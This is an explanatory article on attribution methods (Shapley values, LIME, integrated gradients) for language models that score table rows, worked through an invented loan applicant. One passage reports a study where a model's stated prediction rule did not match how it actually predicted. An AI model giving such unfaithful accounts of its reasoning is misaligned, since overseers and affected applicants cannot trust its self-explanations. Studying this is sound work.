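# Feature attribution and dependence plots for language models that read tables and structured data

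## How a table row reaches a language model, and what there is to explain

Feature attribution gives each input of a predictive model a score for its share in one output. A dependence plot shows how the output changes as one input varies. Both are standard tools for models that read tables, such as credit scorecards and ensembles of decision trees. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to predict how a text continues, now make predictions from the same tables, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than a week. Whether the older tools still have a clear meaning for LLMs depends first on how the table gets into the model.

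In an invented example, a loan applicant has an income of 42,000, a debt ratio of 38% (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and 2 years in the current job. A model gives this applicant a 0.52 probability of repaying. The applicant is one row in the lender's table, and each column name together with its value, such as income with 42,000, is a field. The lender may want to know why the model gave 0.52 and not 0.80. The applicant may have a different question, namely what to change before applying again.

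### Rows, tokens and probabilities

A language model takes in text, so the row must first be written as text, a step called serialisation. The applicant's row might become "income: 42000, debt ratio: 38%, years in job: 2". A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numerals or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an essay in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, puts GPT-5's vocabulary at 200,000 tokens. Tokens do not match fields one to one. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) counts four tokens in "Age: 50", and a tokeniser might well split 42000 into "420" and "00".

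The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Many layers update these lists with information from the other tokens, and the model then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. According to the newsletter essay, an LLM is in this sense a classifier whose classes are the tokens.

A language model can produce the applicant's score of 0.52 in two ways. It can write "0.52" as its answer, or the prompt can end with a yes-or-no question and the user can calculate the score from the probabilities of the answer tokens. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.410, "yes" 0.058, "No" 0.400 and "no" 0.032, with the remaining 0.100 going to other tokens. The two spellings of yes total 0.468 and the two of no total 0.432, so the score is 0.468 / (0.468 + 0.432) = 0.52. Chaudhary and colleagues extract class probabilities this way, summing over the ten most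 probable tokens, because a score based on only one spelling is unstable. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some closed models do not return.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and embedding

The simplest way to get a prediction from a table row is to put the row in a prompt, without training the model on the task. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) took loan records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and wrote each loan's 21 fields into a prompt, one name and value per line. They asked for the probability of full repayment, as a number between 0 and 1, and a brief explanation. They used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained on the LendingClub task, so any knowledge of lending the models used came from their general training.

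A prompt can also include labelled examples. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an entire labelled training table and the unlabelled test rows in one message, and asked for a class for each test row. The model's weights stay fixed, so any learning comes from the text of the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. Accuracy fell as the tables got wider. Table size is also a limit, since Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that a table of 100,000 rows and 20 numeric columns would take about 16 million tokens.

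Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights on labelled rows. *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022), an influential early example, wrote rows as sentences ("The age is 42. The education is Master.") and added a question, such as whether the person earns more than 50,000 dollars. It then took the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and normalised them to sum to one. The model was T0, with 11 billion parameters, tuned on anything from four labelled rows to the full dataset. The paper reports AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. With no labelled rows, the model reached 0.84 on a census income table but only 0.53 on a credit table of 1,000 rows. Tuning on four labelled rows raised the credit score to 0.69.

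T0 is now an old model, but researchers still use the same method. *Transfer Learning of Tabular Data by Finetuning Large Language Models* (2025) uses sentences of the form "Age is 25. Sex is male." and adds descriptions of the columns and the task. Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on compressed strings like "age:50 workclass:private".

On the embedding route, the language model converts the whole serialised row into one list of numbers, and an ordinary classifier, not the language model, makes the prediction from that list. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, wrote patient records as plain lists (body weight, blood pressure, drugs, procedures), embedded them with the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and trained logistic regression on the embeddings. Averaged over four groups of clinical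 tasks, this gave an AUC of 0.769, the same as a model that other researchers had trained specially on health records. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, reached 0.777 from counts of medical codes.

A broader comparison also found that embeddings do not always help. Kolomenko, Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *Embedding World Knowledge into Tabular Models*, tried 256 combinations of embedding model, preprocessing and classifier on two datasets. Only one combination clearly beat boosted trees on the raw columns, with a mean AUC of 0.77 against 0.72. They used only two datasets, but chose them from 2025 so that the embedding models could not have seen them in training.

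Other versions change the steps before or after the embedding. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (Kang, Ram and colleagues, 2026) uses no trained classifier. It predicts a row's label from the labels of the rows whose embeddings are closest in angle, giving closer rows more weight. *Enhancing Tabular Learners with Context-Aware Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a model built on Google's Gemma 3 that reads a sample of the table before it embeds a row, so the same applicant can get a different embedding in a different table. In all these versions, income has no coordinate of its own. The embeddings that Kolomenko and colleagues tested have between 384 and 1,024 coordinates, and each coordinate may depend on every field in the row.

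Purpose-built tabular models such as TabPFN encode each cell's number directly instead of as text, take labelled rows as context, and learn to predict mainly from synthetic tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results across 14 datasets on loan default and 7 on the size of losses. But the core model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) still needs a separate step to turn text columns into numbers.

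### What a fixed list of columns provides

Boosted trees dominated prediction from tables for about twenty years, according to *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), the *Nature* article that presented a version of TabPFN. Baesens and colleagues describe boosted trees, often paired with an explanation method applied afterwards, as the standard choice for accurate credit scorecards. SHAP, the popular explanation method, estimates Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs.

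The pairing works because a tree model is a function of a fixed list of columns. For the applicant,

f(income, debt ratio, years in job) = f(42000, 0.38, 2) = 0.52.

To test how income affects the output, one changes the income value to 30,000, leaves the other two values alone and runs the model again. The new input has the same form as the old one, and any change in the output is due to the income value. The other rows of the table supply plausible values to try. Most attribution methods and all dependence plots repeat this substitution many times. These methods have problems even here. For example, an income of 200,000 with a debt ratio of 90% may match no real applicant, but it is at least clear what input the model received.

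With a prompt there is more to write down:

output = F( T(fields; names, order, wording), instructions, example rows ).

Here T is the serialisation, which turns the three fields into text, and F is the language model. If everything except the fields is held fixed, the model's output is again a function of three fields. This is the main argument for reusing the old tools. As the newsletter essay points out, methods that change inputs and observe outputs work without any information about what happens in between. The argument is correct, but the resulting explanation is of the model combined with one way of writing the prompt, and a different way of writing it may give different scores for the same applicant.

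Renaming "debt ratio" to "column 2" does not change a trained tree model's predictions. Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether column names matter to TabLLM by dropping them in one test and consistently attaching the wrong name to each value in another. Both changes reduced accuracy when the model had few or no labelled rows, although the wrong names made a difference only up to 16 rows. Scrambling the values reduced accuracy more than scrambling the names. A field in a prompt therefore affects the prediction partly through its name, and the size of that part depends on how much the model has been trained on the table.

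Names and values also lead a language model to draw on knowledge from outside the table. AlMarri and colleagues removed the loan's issue date and the borrower's address before prompting, partly to stop the models from using what they might know about the economy in a given year or about a region. A tree model trained on the same table treats an address as one more category, but a language model may associate it with a neighbourhood and what people have written about it.

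Wording also matters, at least without training. With no labelled rows, TabLLM did better when each row was written as sentences than as a bare list, but the advantage was gone by eight labelled rows. When Hegselmann and colleagues had other language models write the sentences, some of the texts included invented claims, such as that a car was "a good choice". An attribution for the field "doors: 4" could then partly reflect a claim that isn't in the table.

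The fields in a prompt can also be listed in different orders. Three fields have 6 possible orders, and the 21 fields of the LendingClub prompt have about 5 × 10^19. A trained tree model looks up each column by its position or name, so the order in which the values were typed doesn't affect the result. But a language model reads the fields as a sequence, and nothing in its design guarantees the same answer for two different orders.

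The model's output also depends on the instructions and example rows in the prompt, which are not fields of the applicant. In the health-record study, the text began with the question to be answered, such as whether the patient would stay more than 7 days, so the same record can have a different embedding for each question. When the prompt includes example rows, replacing one past borrower with another may change the applicant's output of 0.52 even if the applicant's income, debt ratio and years in the job stay the same. TabPFN's predictions also depend on the labelled rows in its input, but those rows stay in numeric columns.

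A tree model needs something in the income slot, but a language model can still read a prompt with no income line. An explanation therefore needs a removal rule that specifies what text the model receives when a field counts as absent.

### Four questions about one output

"Why did the model give 0.52?" can mean at least four things. One is which fields moved this output. The answer is an attribution, which gives each field a score for this one applicant. It always compares the applicant with some reference, such as an average applicant or a prompt with fields missing.

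It may instead mean how the output changes as a field changes, which a curve can show. Suppose that, with the applicant's income and time in the job held fixed, the output is 0.52 for any debt ratio between 30% and 45%, and 0.35 above that. The applicant's debt ratio of 38% then adds 0.17 to the output compared with a ratio of 50%. But the curve is flat around 38%, so paying off a little debt would not change the output. The comparison gives the lender a reason for the output, but an applicant who wants advice on what to change needs the curve.

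Unlike a decision tree, a language model can also be asked how it reached its prediction. The model generates its answer, called a self-explanation, token by token like any other text. AlMarri and colleagues collected two kinds. One accompanied the model's probability for a particular loan. For the other, they gave the model a feature without an applicant and asked whether its effect would be positive, negative or neutral. A sensible answer to that question shows that the model can state common views about lending. We have to check its outputs to find out whether those views also governed the 0.52 it gave.

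The last question is what the model computed internally. One model might multiply 42,000 by 0.38 to get yearly debt payments of 15,960, then compare the remaining 26,040 with the cost of living. Another could instead have stored which combinations of income and debt ratio tend to go with repayment. If both give the same output for every applicant, every attribution and curve calculated from those outputs is also the same. Distinguishing the models requires evidence from their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while producing its answer.

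For one applicant and one output of 0.52, the four questions can have four different answers. Garnelo and Czarnecki give a small demonstration of how such answers can differ. On 20 tasks with only two input columns, they asked the model for predictions and for the rule behind them, then drew the boundary that the stated rule implies. The predictions and the rule both fitted the data in 6 tasks, and neither did in 10. In the other 4, the predictions largely fitted but the rule did not, so the model was predicting well by some means other than the one it described. Garnelo and Czarnecki could not identify those means because they had no access to weights or activations, and they call their account behavioural.

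## What counts as a feature, as its absence and as the output

Suppose the lender deletes the income line from the applicant's prompt and the output falls from 0.52 to 0.48. Income then gets an attribution of +0.04. If the lender instead keeps the line but changes the figure to 65,000, the average income of past borrowers, the output rises from 0.52 to 0.60 and income gets −0.08. The applicant and the model are the same in both tests, so the attributions differ because the tests represent the absence of income differently.

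An attribution has a definite value only once someone has chosen the unit that receives a score, the rule for removing it and the output to explain. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, all work by simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they explain and how they then summarise the effects. With a tree model, the table's columns are the features, but with a prompt the user also has to decide what counts as a feature.

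### The unit that receives a score

Attribution methods for text often score single tokens. This can be reasonable for prose, because removing one word usually just makes a sentence vaguer, but removing a digit from a number can turn it into a different number. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that deleting the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0". The prompt now describes a newborn. Any change in the output is the effect of changing the age from 50 to 0, but the method attributes it to the digit "5" as if the prompt had only lost some information.

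The applicant's income has the same problem if the tokeniser splits it into "420" and "00". Deleting "00" leaves an income of 420. If the output then fell from 0.52 to 0.20, the two zeros would get a score of +0.32, eight times the +0.04 for deleting the whole line. Adding up the token scores does not help, because each comes from a prompt with a wrong income rather than no income.

Deleting only the value leaves "income:" with nothing after it, like a blank on a form, and deleting only the name leaves an unlabelled 42000. Only deleting the whole field removes the statement about income, so Chaudhary and colleagues switch each name and its value on or off together. This needs no special machinery because, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains, a method that works by changing inputs can treat any group of tokens as one input.

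Units can also be larger than a field. Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, present PRISM, a method that scores "factors". For a table, these are the columns, minus any duplicates. For doctors' discharge notes, a language model first condenses the text into eight summaries, such as one of the patient's overall health, and each summary gets one score. Nan and colleagues require the factors not to overlap and to cover, together, the information the model needs.

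If the prompt contains labelled past borrowers, a whole example row can count as one feature, and its score is the effect of having that borrower in the prompt. Nan and colleagues left such prompts out of their study. They note that explaining a prediction made with examples requires separating the influence of the model's own knowledge from that of the examples.

### Column names and field order

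Much of the score for "income: 42000" can come from the name "income". *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on numeric prediction tasks from 20 scientific datasets. It measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. Correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 over the same numbers without names when the prompt had five labelled examples, and by 0.04 when it had 100.

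When Ma and colleagues attached the same names to the wrong columns, the gain at five examples shrank to 0.046, so relevant vocabulary alone did not produce the full gain. With names from an unrelated subject, the models did slightly worse than with no names.

A feature's name can even set the direction of an effect. A beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. Ma and colleagues calculated five examples in which depth and width were always equal, so a model could not tell from the numbers which input was which, and then asked about beams where the two differed. They ran each test once with the right names and once with the names swapped. Over 25 tasks of this kind, each built on a physical formula, swapping the names without changing the values reversed the predicted relation in 68.6% of 2,500 paired tests. When some examples contradicted the names, the share of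 the prediction due to the names rather than the examples ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

A renaming test can measure the harm from wrong names rather than the benefit of correct ones. Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reran TabLLM with names that were correct, shuffled or masked. On the credit table, the AUC with correct names was 0.066 higher than with shuffled names but 0.003 lower than with masked ones. So the correct names gave no benefit there, and the shuffled names did harm. On a bank dataset, the AUC with correct names was 0.032 lower than with shuffled names but 0.089 higher than with masked ones. The same ambiguity arose with the applicant's income, where comparing with a different value and comparing with no value gave opposite signs.

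The language model TabuLa-8B was trained to predict from tables. Like TabLLM, it benefits from informative column names mainly when labelled examples are few, according to *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024). Informative names also have a small effect when a language model builds a predictor instead of scoring the rows itself. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), replacing all names and category values with codes raised the average test error by 1.1 percentage points across eight datasets, though the error fell on two of them.

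Renaming a column can alter a model's predictions even when the old and new names are both meaningless. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) generated data from a linear formula with ten inputs and renamed the inputs from "X0", "X1" and so on to "First_Variable", "Second_Variable" and so on. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's average error changed by 26% for normally distributed inputs and by 82% for exponentially distributed ones. After fine-tuning on 4,000 rows, renaming changed the error by about 2%. Shuffling the columns changed the error by up to 12% with examples in the prompt and by up to 3% after fine-tuning. Presenting the data as JSON instead of sentences changed the error by 24% for the normally distributed inputs, even after fine-tuning.

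These percentages compare average errors, in either direction. Two column orders could have the same average error and still give one applicant different outputs, so the figures may understate the effect of column order on a single explanation. On the other hand, GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. Ma and colleagues tested much newer models but kept the columns in their original order, so their results don't show whether newer models depend less on order.

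Deleting a field also shifts the fields after it. Without the income line, the debt ratio moves up to first place. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, gave more attention (the weight a network places on earlier tokens) to names and values near the start or end of an example than to those in the middle. Some of the +0.04 for income may therefore come from the debt ratio's new position.

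*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) suggests varying the order, separators and descriptions to see whether explanations hold up, and replacing column names in the prompt with codes such as f1 and f2. Using codes only makes sense if the lender also uses the coded prompt for its decisions, since changing the names can change the output.

### The removal rule

Let S be the set of fields that stay as they are, and x_S the applicant's values for those fields. A removal rule defines v(S), the output that the explanation assigns to S. When we score income by removing it alone, S contains the debt ratio and the years in the job, and its score is 0.52 − v(S). Shapley values use the same function v for many sets S.

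In this example, the lender has three past borrowers, with incomes of 30,000, 50,000 and 115,000, which average 65,000. Combined with the applicant's own debt ratio and time in the job, these incomes give outputs of 0.45, 0.56 and 0.67. Only the first two borrowers resemble the applicant in debt ratio and time in the job. In the formulas, F is the model, T writes the row as text, r is a fixed reference row and z is a row from the lender's table. Both r and z supply only the fields outside S.

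| Removal rule | v(S) | What the model reads about income | v(S) here | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | F(T(x_S)) | nothing | 0.48 | +0.04 |
| Marked unknown | F(T(x_S, "unknown")) | "income: unknown" | 0.41 | +0.11 |
| Fixed value | F(T(x_S, r)) | 65,000 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| Interventional | mean of F(T(x_S, z)) over all rows z | 30,000, 50,000 and 115,000 in turn | 0.56 | −0.04 |
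| Conditional | mean of F(T(x_S, z)) over rows z that match x_S | 30,000 and 50,000 in turn | 0.505 | +0.015 |

The fixed-value score of −0.08 means that an income of 42,000 is worse for this applicant than an income of 65,000. The applicant can learn very little from that score without knowing that the comparison is with 65,000. The deletion score of +0.04 means that the output is higher when the prompt states this income than when it does not mention income. An applicant needs the fixed-value comparison to find out whether the income is a weak point, and deletion to decide whether to state it at all.

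Tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point to use as the fixed value, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), and the choice of zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. In their stroke example, Nan and colleagues compare each person with a 40-year-old man who has no hypertension and no heart disease. A 52-year-old woman without heart disease gets a score of exactly 0 for the heart disease field, because she and the reference person have the same entry. If the reference person had heart disease, not having it would probably have counted in her favour.

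### Missing fields and impossible rows

Deleting a field or marking it "unknown" requires no reference value, but a missing field can itself be informative. People who leave their income off a loan form may have a reason, and a language model may have learned the association from text. Nan and colleagues chose a reference person because they consider blanks and entries like "unknown" or "not provided" a source of bias. They warn that a model may overestimate someone's risk of a disease only because some information is "unknown". If leaving out income lowers the output, part of the +0.04 comes from the field being filled in, whatever the amount.

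How unusual a shortened prompt is for a model depends on its earlier inputs. A model fine-tuned only on complete rows has never received a prompt without an income line. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, routinely left missing values out of their prompts, so shortened rows were ordinary inputs for their model.

Filling in values from elsewhere keeps the row complete but can produce an impossible combination. Suppose the lender's table also lists monthly debt payments, and the applicant pays 1,330, which is 38% of their monthly income (42,000 divided by twelve). If the interventional rule changes the annual income to 115,000 and leaves the rest alone, the prompt still gives a debt ratio of 38%, although the payments would be about 14% of the new income. A decision tree still compares each number with its thresholds, but a language model has learned what a debt ratio is, so its output may change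 because the figures contradict each other. That change then counts towards the score for income.

The conditional rule avoids such rows by drawing only incomes that fit the remaining fields, but it can give credit to a field the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They also computed scores for body mass index, which was not an input. It got zero under the interventional rule but a share of the credit under the conditional rule, because knowing someone's body mass index changes their expected waist circumference.

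The LendingClub prompts, for instance, left out the borrower's address, yet a conditional score for the address could still differ from zero. That score could help the lender by revealing that the remaining fields partly indicate the borrower's neighbourhood, but it would be wrong to tell the applicant that the model had used the address.

Researchers disagree about which of the two rules should be standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the main positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional rule for almost all uses, because the conditional rule confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional rule for risk management, because the interventional rule tests the model on inputs that never occur and can produce implausibly large scores for correlated fields. Covert and colleagues also favour the conditional rule,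 because they consider it the only one consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the explanation is about the model or the data. For loans, they chose to explain the model. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score, and set the top features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the test is not fully independent of the interventional score, because in a linear model that score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the change the test measures.

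Their distinction is still the most useful guide for prompts. Which fields moved the 0.52 is a question about the model, so it favours an interventional or fixed-value comparison, provided someone checks the substituted rows for contradictions. The conditional rule is also hard to apply because, with 21 fields, hardly any past borrower will match the applicant on the other 20. The user must therefore estimate the missing values with another model, whose errors affect the scores. AlMarri and colleagues use a simpler method, filling in absent fields from five averages, each calculated over a cluster of similar rows.

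### The number to explain

The applicant's score of 0.52 was the total probability of the spellings of "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no". Explaining the token "Yes" alone can give a feature a very different attribution. In the full prompt, "Yes" had a probability of 0.410 and "yes" 0.058. Suppose that removing the income line changes these to 0.300 and 0.132, and that the two spellings of "no" then total 0.468. The score becomes 0.432 / 0.900 = 0.48, so income still gets 0.52 − 0.48 = +0.04. For "Yes" alone, income gets 0.410 − 0.300 = +0.110, mostly because removing the line moves probability to the lower-case spelling.

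Dividing by the total also has a drawback. If most fields are missing from a prompt, the model might be so likely to ask for more information that "yes" and "no" together get only 5% of the probability. The score would then depend entirely on that 5%.

The size of an attribution also depends on the scale of the output. Nan and colleagues use log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this scale, a fall in probability from 0.52 to 0.48 is 0.16 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.91 is 0.63, although both are 0.04 in probability. Other methods explain a similarity score. Chaudhary and colleagues measure how close the class probabilities stay to those for the full row, and *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares the text of each answer with the answer to the full prompt. These scores show how much a field matters but not whether it helped or hurt the applicant.

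Any model can be asked to write out a probability, and AlMarri and colleagues use this as the output, but the answers can be coarse. When Nan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini directly for the risk that a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, it often answered 0.35 or 0.65 for quite different patients. If removing a field leaves the answer at 0.35, that field's score is zero, even if the model's token probabilities have shifted.

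PRISM gets finer numbers by asking the model about a case with and without the factor in the same prompt, then adds up the scores to get a new probability. For one patient who did return to hospital, the direct answer was 0.35 and the PRISM total was 0.79. The new probabilities can be better predictions. On census income data with GPT-4.1-mini, they reached an AUC of 0.851, against 0.819 for the best direct method. But the scores explain only the new probability, so a hospital that acted on the direct answer of 0.35 would still have no explanation for it.

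According to the newsletter essay, GPT-5 and Claude return no token probabilities, and GPT-4 and Gemini return only those of the most probable tokens. The user can then use the predicted label instead, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Deleting income lowers the applicant's probability of yes from 0.52 to 0.48, which flips the label and gives income a score of 1. Replacing income with 65,000 raises the probability to 0.60, but the score is 0 because only changes that flip the label are counted.

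Repeated sampling estimates the probability, but slowly. Distinguishing a probability of 0.52 from one of 0.48 with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) takes about 1,250 sampled answers per prompt.

The same difficulty arises when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of yes is then an average over all the reasoning texts r it might produce:

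P(yes) = Σ P(r) × P(yes, given r).

If the model's reasoning concludes that the applicant will repay, the probability of "Yes" right after it may be 0.99. That number mainly reflects agreement with the reasoning. Deleting income from the prompt while keeping the reasoning would change the number little, because the reasoning still discusses income. Explaining the 0.52 requires deleting income, letting the model reason again, and repeating this many times.

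Shapley values should add up to the difference between the outputs for the full prompt and for an empty one, but variation between runs also breaks this property. Naudot and colleagues show that the sum adds and subtracts the output for each intermediate set of fields, and these terms cancel only if they are equal. If a prompt with only the income line yields 0.50 on one call and 0.44 on the next, part of the difference stays in the total. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it restores the sum, but a rerun with new answers can still produce different scores. Averaging several answers per set reduces that variation but requires more model calls. AlMarri and colleagues estimate that explaining one loan took about 440 calls with one answer per set, so ten answers per set would take about 4,400.

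## Attribution scores: Shapley values, local surrogates and gradients

Deleting the income line from the applicant's full prompt lowers the output from 0.52 to 0.48. If the prompt contains only income and time in the job, deleting income lowers the output from 0.74 to 0.66, twice as much. The effect of a field depends on what else is in the prompt, so an attribution method needs a rule for turning several effects into one score. Shapley values average the effects, LIME fits a simple formula to them, and integrated gradients add up many small changes along a path from a reference input to the applicant's input.

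### Shapley values

The example continues with deletion as the removal rule. The lender runs the model on all eight combinations of the three fields:

| Fields in the prompt | Output v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.70 |
| income | 0.76 |
| debt ratio | 0.58 |
| time in job | 0.66 |
| income, debt ratio | 0.62 |
| income, time in job | 0.74 |
| debt ratio, time in job | 0.48 |
| all three | 0.52 |

The 0.70 in the top row is the output for a prompt that contains the question but nothing about the applicant. Now add the fields one at a time. In the order income, debt ratio, time in job, the output goes from 0.70 to 0.76, then to 0.62, then to 0.52. Income adds 0.06, the debt ratio takes away 0.14 and time in the job takes away 0.10. Other orders give other effects, and a field's Shapley value is its average effect over all of them:

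| Order | Income | Debt ratio | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, time | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| income, time, debt | +0.06 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| debt, income, time | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| debt, time, income | +0.04 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| time, income, debt | +0.08 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| time, debt, income | +0.04 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| **Average** | **+0.053** | **−0.167** | **−0.067** |

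The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of fields that come before field i, out of n fields in total:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the fields in S come before i. With three fields it is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if S has one field and 1/3 if S has two. For income this gives 0.06/3 + 0.04/6 + 0.08/6 + 0.04/3 = 0.053, the same as the table.

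Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. It is the only formula that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the full and the empty prompt, here 0.52 − 0.70 = −0.18. Symmetry means that two fields get the same score if adding either one to any set of other fields has the same effect. The null player axiom means that a field that never changes the output gets a score of zero. Linearity means that if the explained output is the average of two outputs, for example from two wordings of the prompt, each score is the average of the two separate scores.

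*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, brought this result to machine learning. It describes six explanation methods as versions of one additive form, in which the input scores add up to the prediction, and proposes Shapley values as the standard they approximate. However, the axioms are about v, which depends on the removal rule. Adding any line to an LLM's prompt usually changes the output a little, so few fields get a score of exactly zero, even if the model makes no sensible use of them.

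These scores show that the debt ratio accounts for most of the fall from 0.70 to 0.52 and that income offsets part of it. They do not show what the applicant should change. The debt ratio has the largest score, but small changes to it around 38% would not affect the output. A higher income would raise the output, even though income's score is already positive. The 0.70 is the output when the model has no information about the applicant, which may be far from the output for a typical borrower, so the −0.18 does not measure how this applicant compares with others.

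Shapley values are also the wrong measure for an applicant deciding whether to leave one line off the form, because they average in effects from shorter prompts that are irrelevant to that choice. Leaving out only the debt ratio would raise the output by 0.22, to 0.74. Naudot and colleagues call this single deletion the counterfactual attribution. Its scores here are +0.04, −0.22 and −0.10. They add up to −0.28 rather than −0.18 because each deletion from the full prompt also removes the field's interactions with the others.

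### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model near one case with a surrogate that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed it for any classifier. For a serialised row, the procedure is as follows:

1. Write the applicant as a list of ones, one per field, where 1 means present and 0 means absent.
2. Draw random versions of the list with some ones changed to zeros, and build the prompt for each version.
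3. Run the model on every prompt and record the output.
4. Give each version a weight of exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the full row and σ is a width that the user chooses.
5. Pick at most K fields with the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and fit a weighted linear formula to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores.

The width σ sets the weight of the shorter prompts in the fit. In the example, suppose the fit uses all eight prompts and keeps all three fields. If each deleted field halves a prompt's weight, the scores are +0.051 for income, −0.182 for the debt ratio and −0.076 for time in the job. With equal weights, they are +0.055, −0.165 and −0.065. As σ shrinks, they approach the single-deletion scores of +0.04, −0.22 and −0.10. The model is the same throughout, and nothing about the applicant determines the right width. With a larger table, the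 scores also vary randomly, because LIME then samples only some of the possible prompts. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting LIME explanations.

A linear formula also does not always reproduce the prediction it explains. With equal weights, it gives 0.545 for the full prompt, while the model gives 0.52. SHAP scores have no such gap, which *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) treats as an important difference between the two methods. Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, runs the same kind of regression, but it uses different weights and forces the formula to match the model on both the empty and the full prompt.

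Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits of local surrogates. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear formula will describe it faithfully, so they suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs and showing the result to the user. The choice of units can also hide a behaviour completely. For example, no list of present and absent image regions can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A prompt has similar properties that belong to no field, such as the order of the lines.

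LIME requires only a language model's outputs, but it requires many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. An LLM that takes half a second per prompt would take about 42 minutes to process 5,000 prompts in sequence.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. It takes little compute, but it can miss inputs that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The applicant's debt ratio of 38% is also on a flat part of the curve, so its gradient score would be zero.

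Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

For f, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. With many inputs, the scores always add up to the full change, F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values.

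Text has no halfway point between "income: 42000" and a missing line, so the path from the reference to the input runs through the embeddings. The user looks up the embedding of every token in the prompt and chooses reference embeddings for the tokens of the three fields. The user then creates, say, 50 intermediate versions between the two sets of embeddings, computes the gradient of the explained output at each one and averages the gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros as the reference for text. No token has that embedding, and the intermediate points don't match any text either, so the model's responses to them may reveal little about how it handles real prompts. A reference row such as "income: 65000" avoids the zeros, but its tokens must pair up one to one with the applicant's.

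The result is one score per coordinate of each token's embedding. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters uses 4,096 coordinates per token, so a five-token debt ratio line gets 20,480 scores. Individual coordinates have no meaning a lender could use. Rotating the coordinate system and adjusting the rest of the network to match would change the coordinates' scores, but not their sum for each token or the model's outputs.

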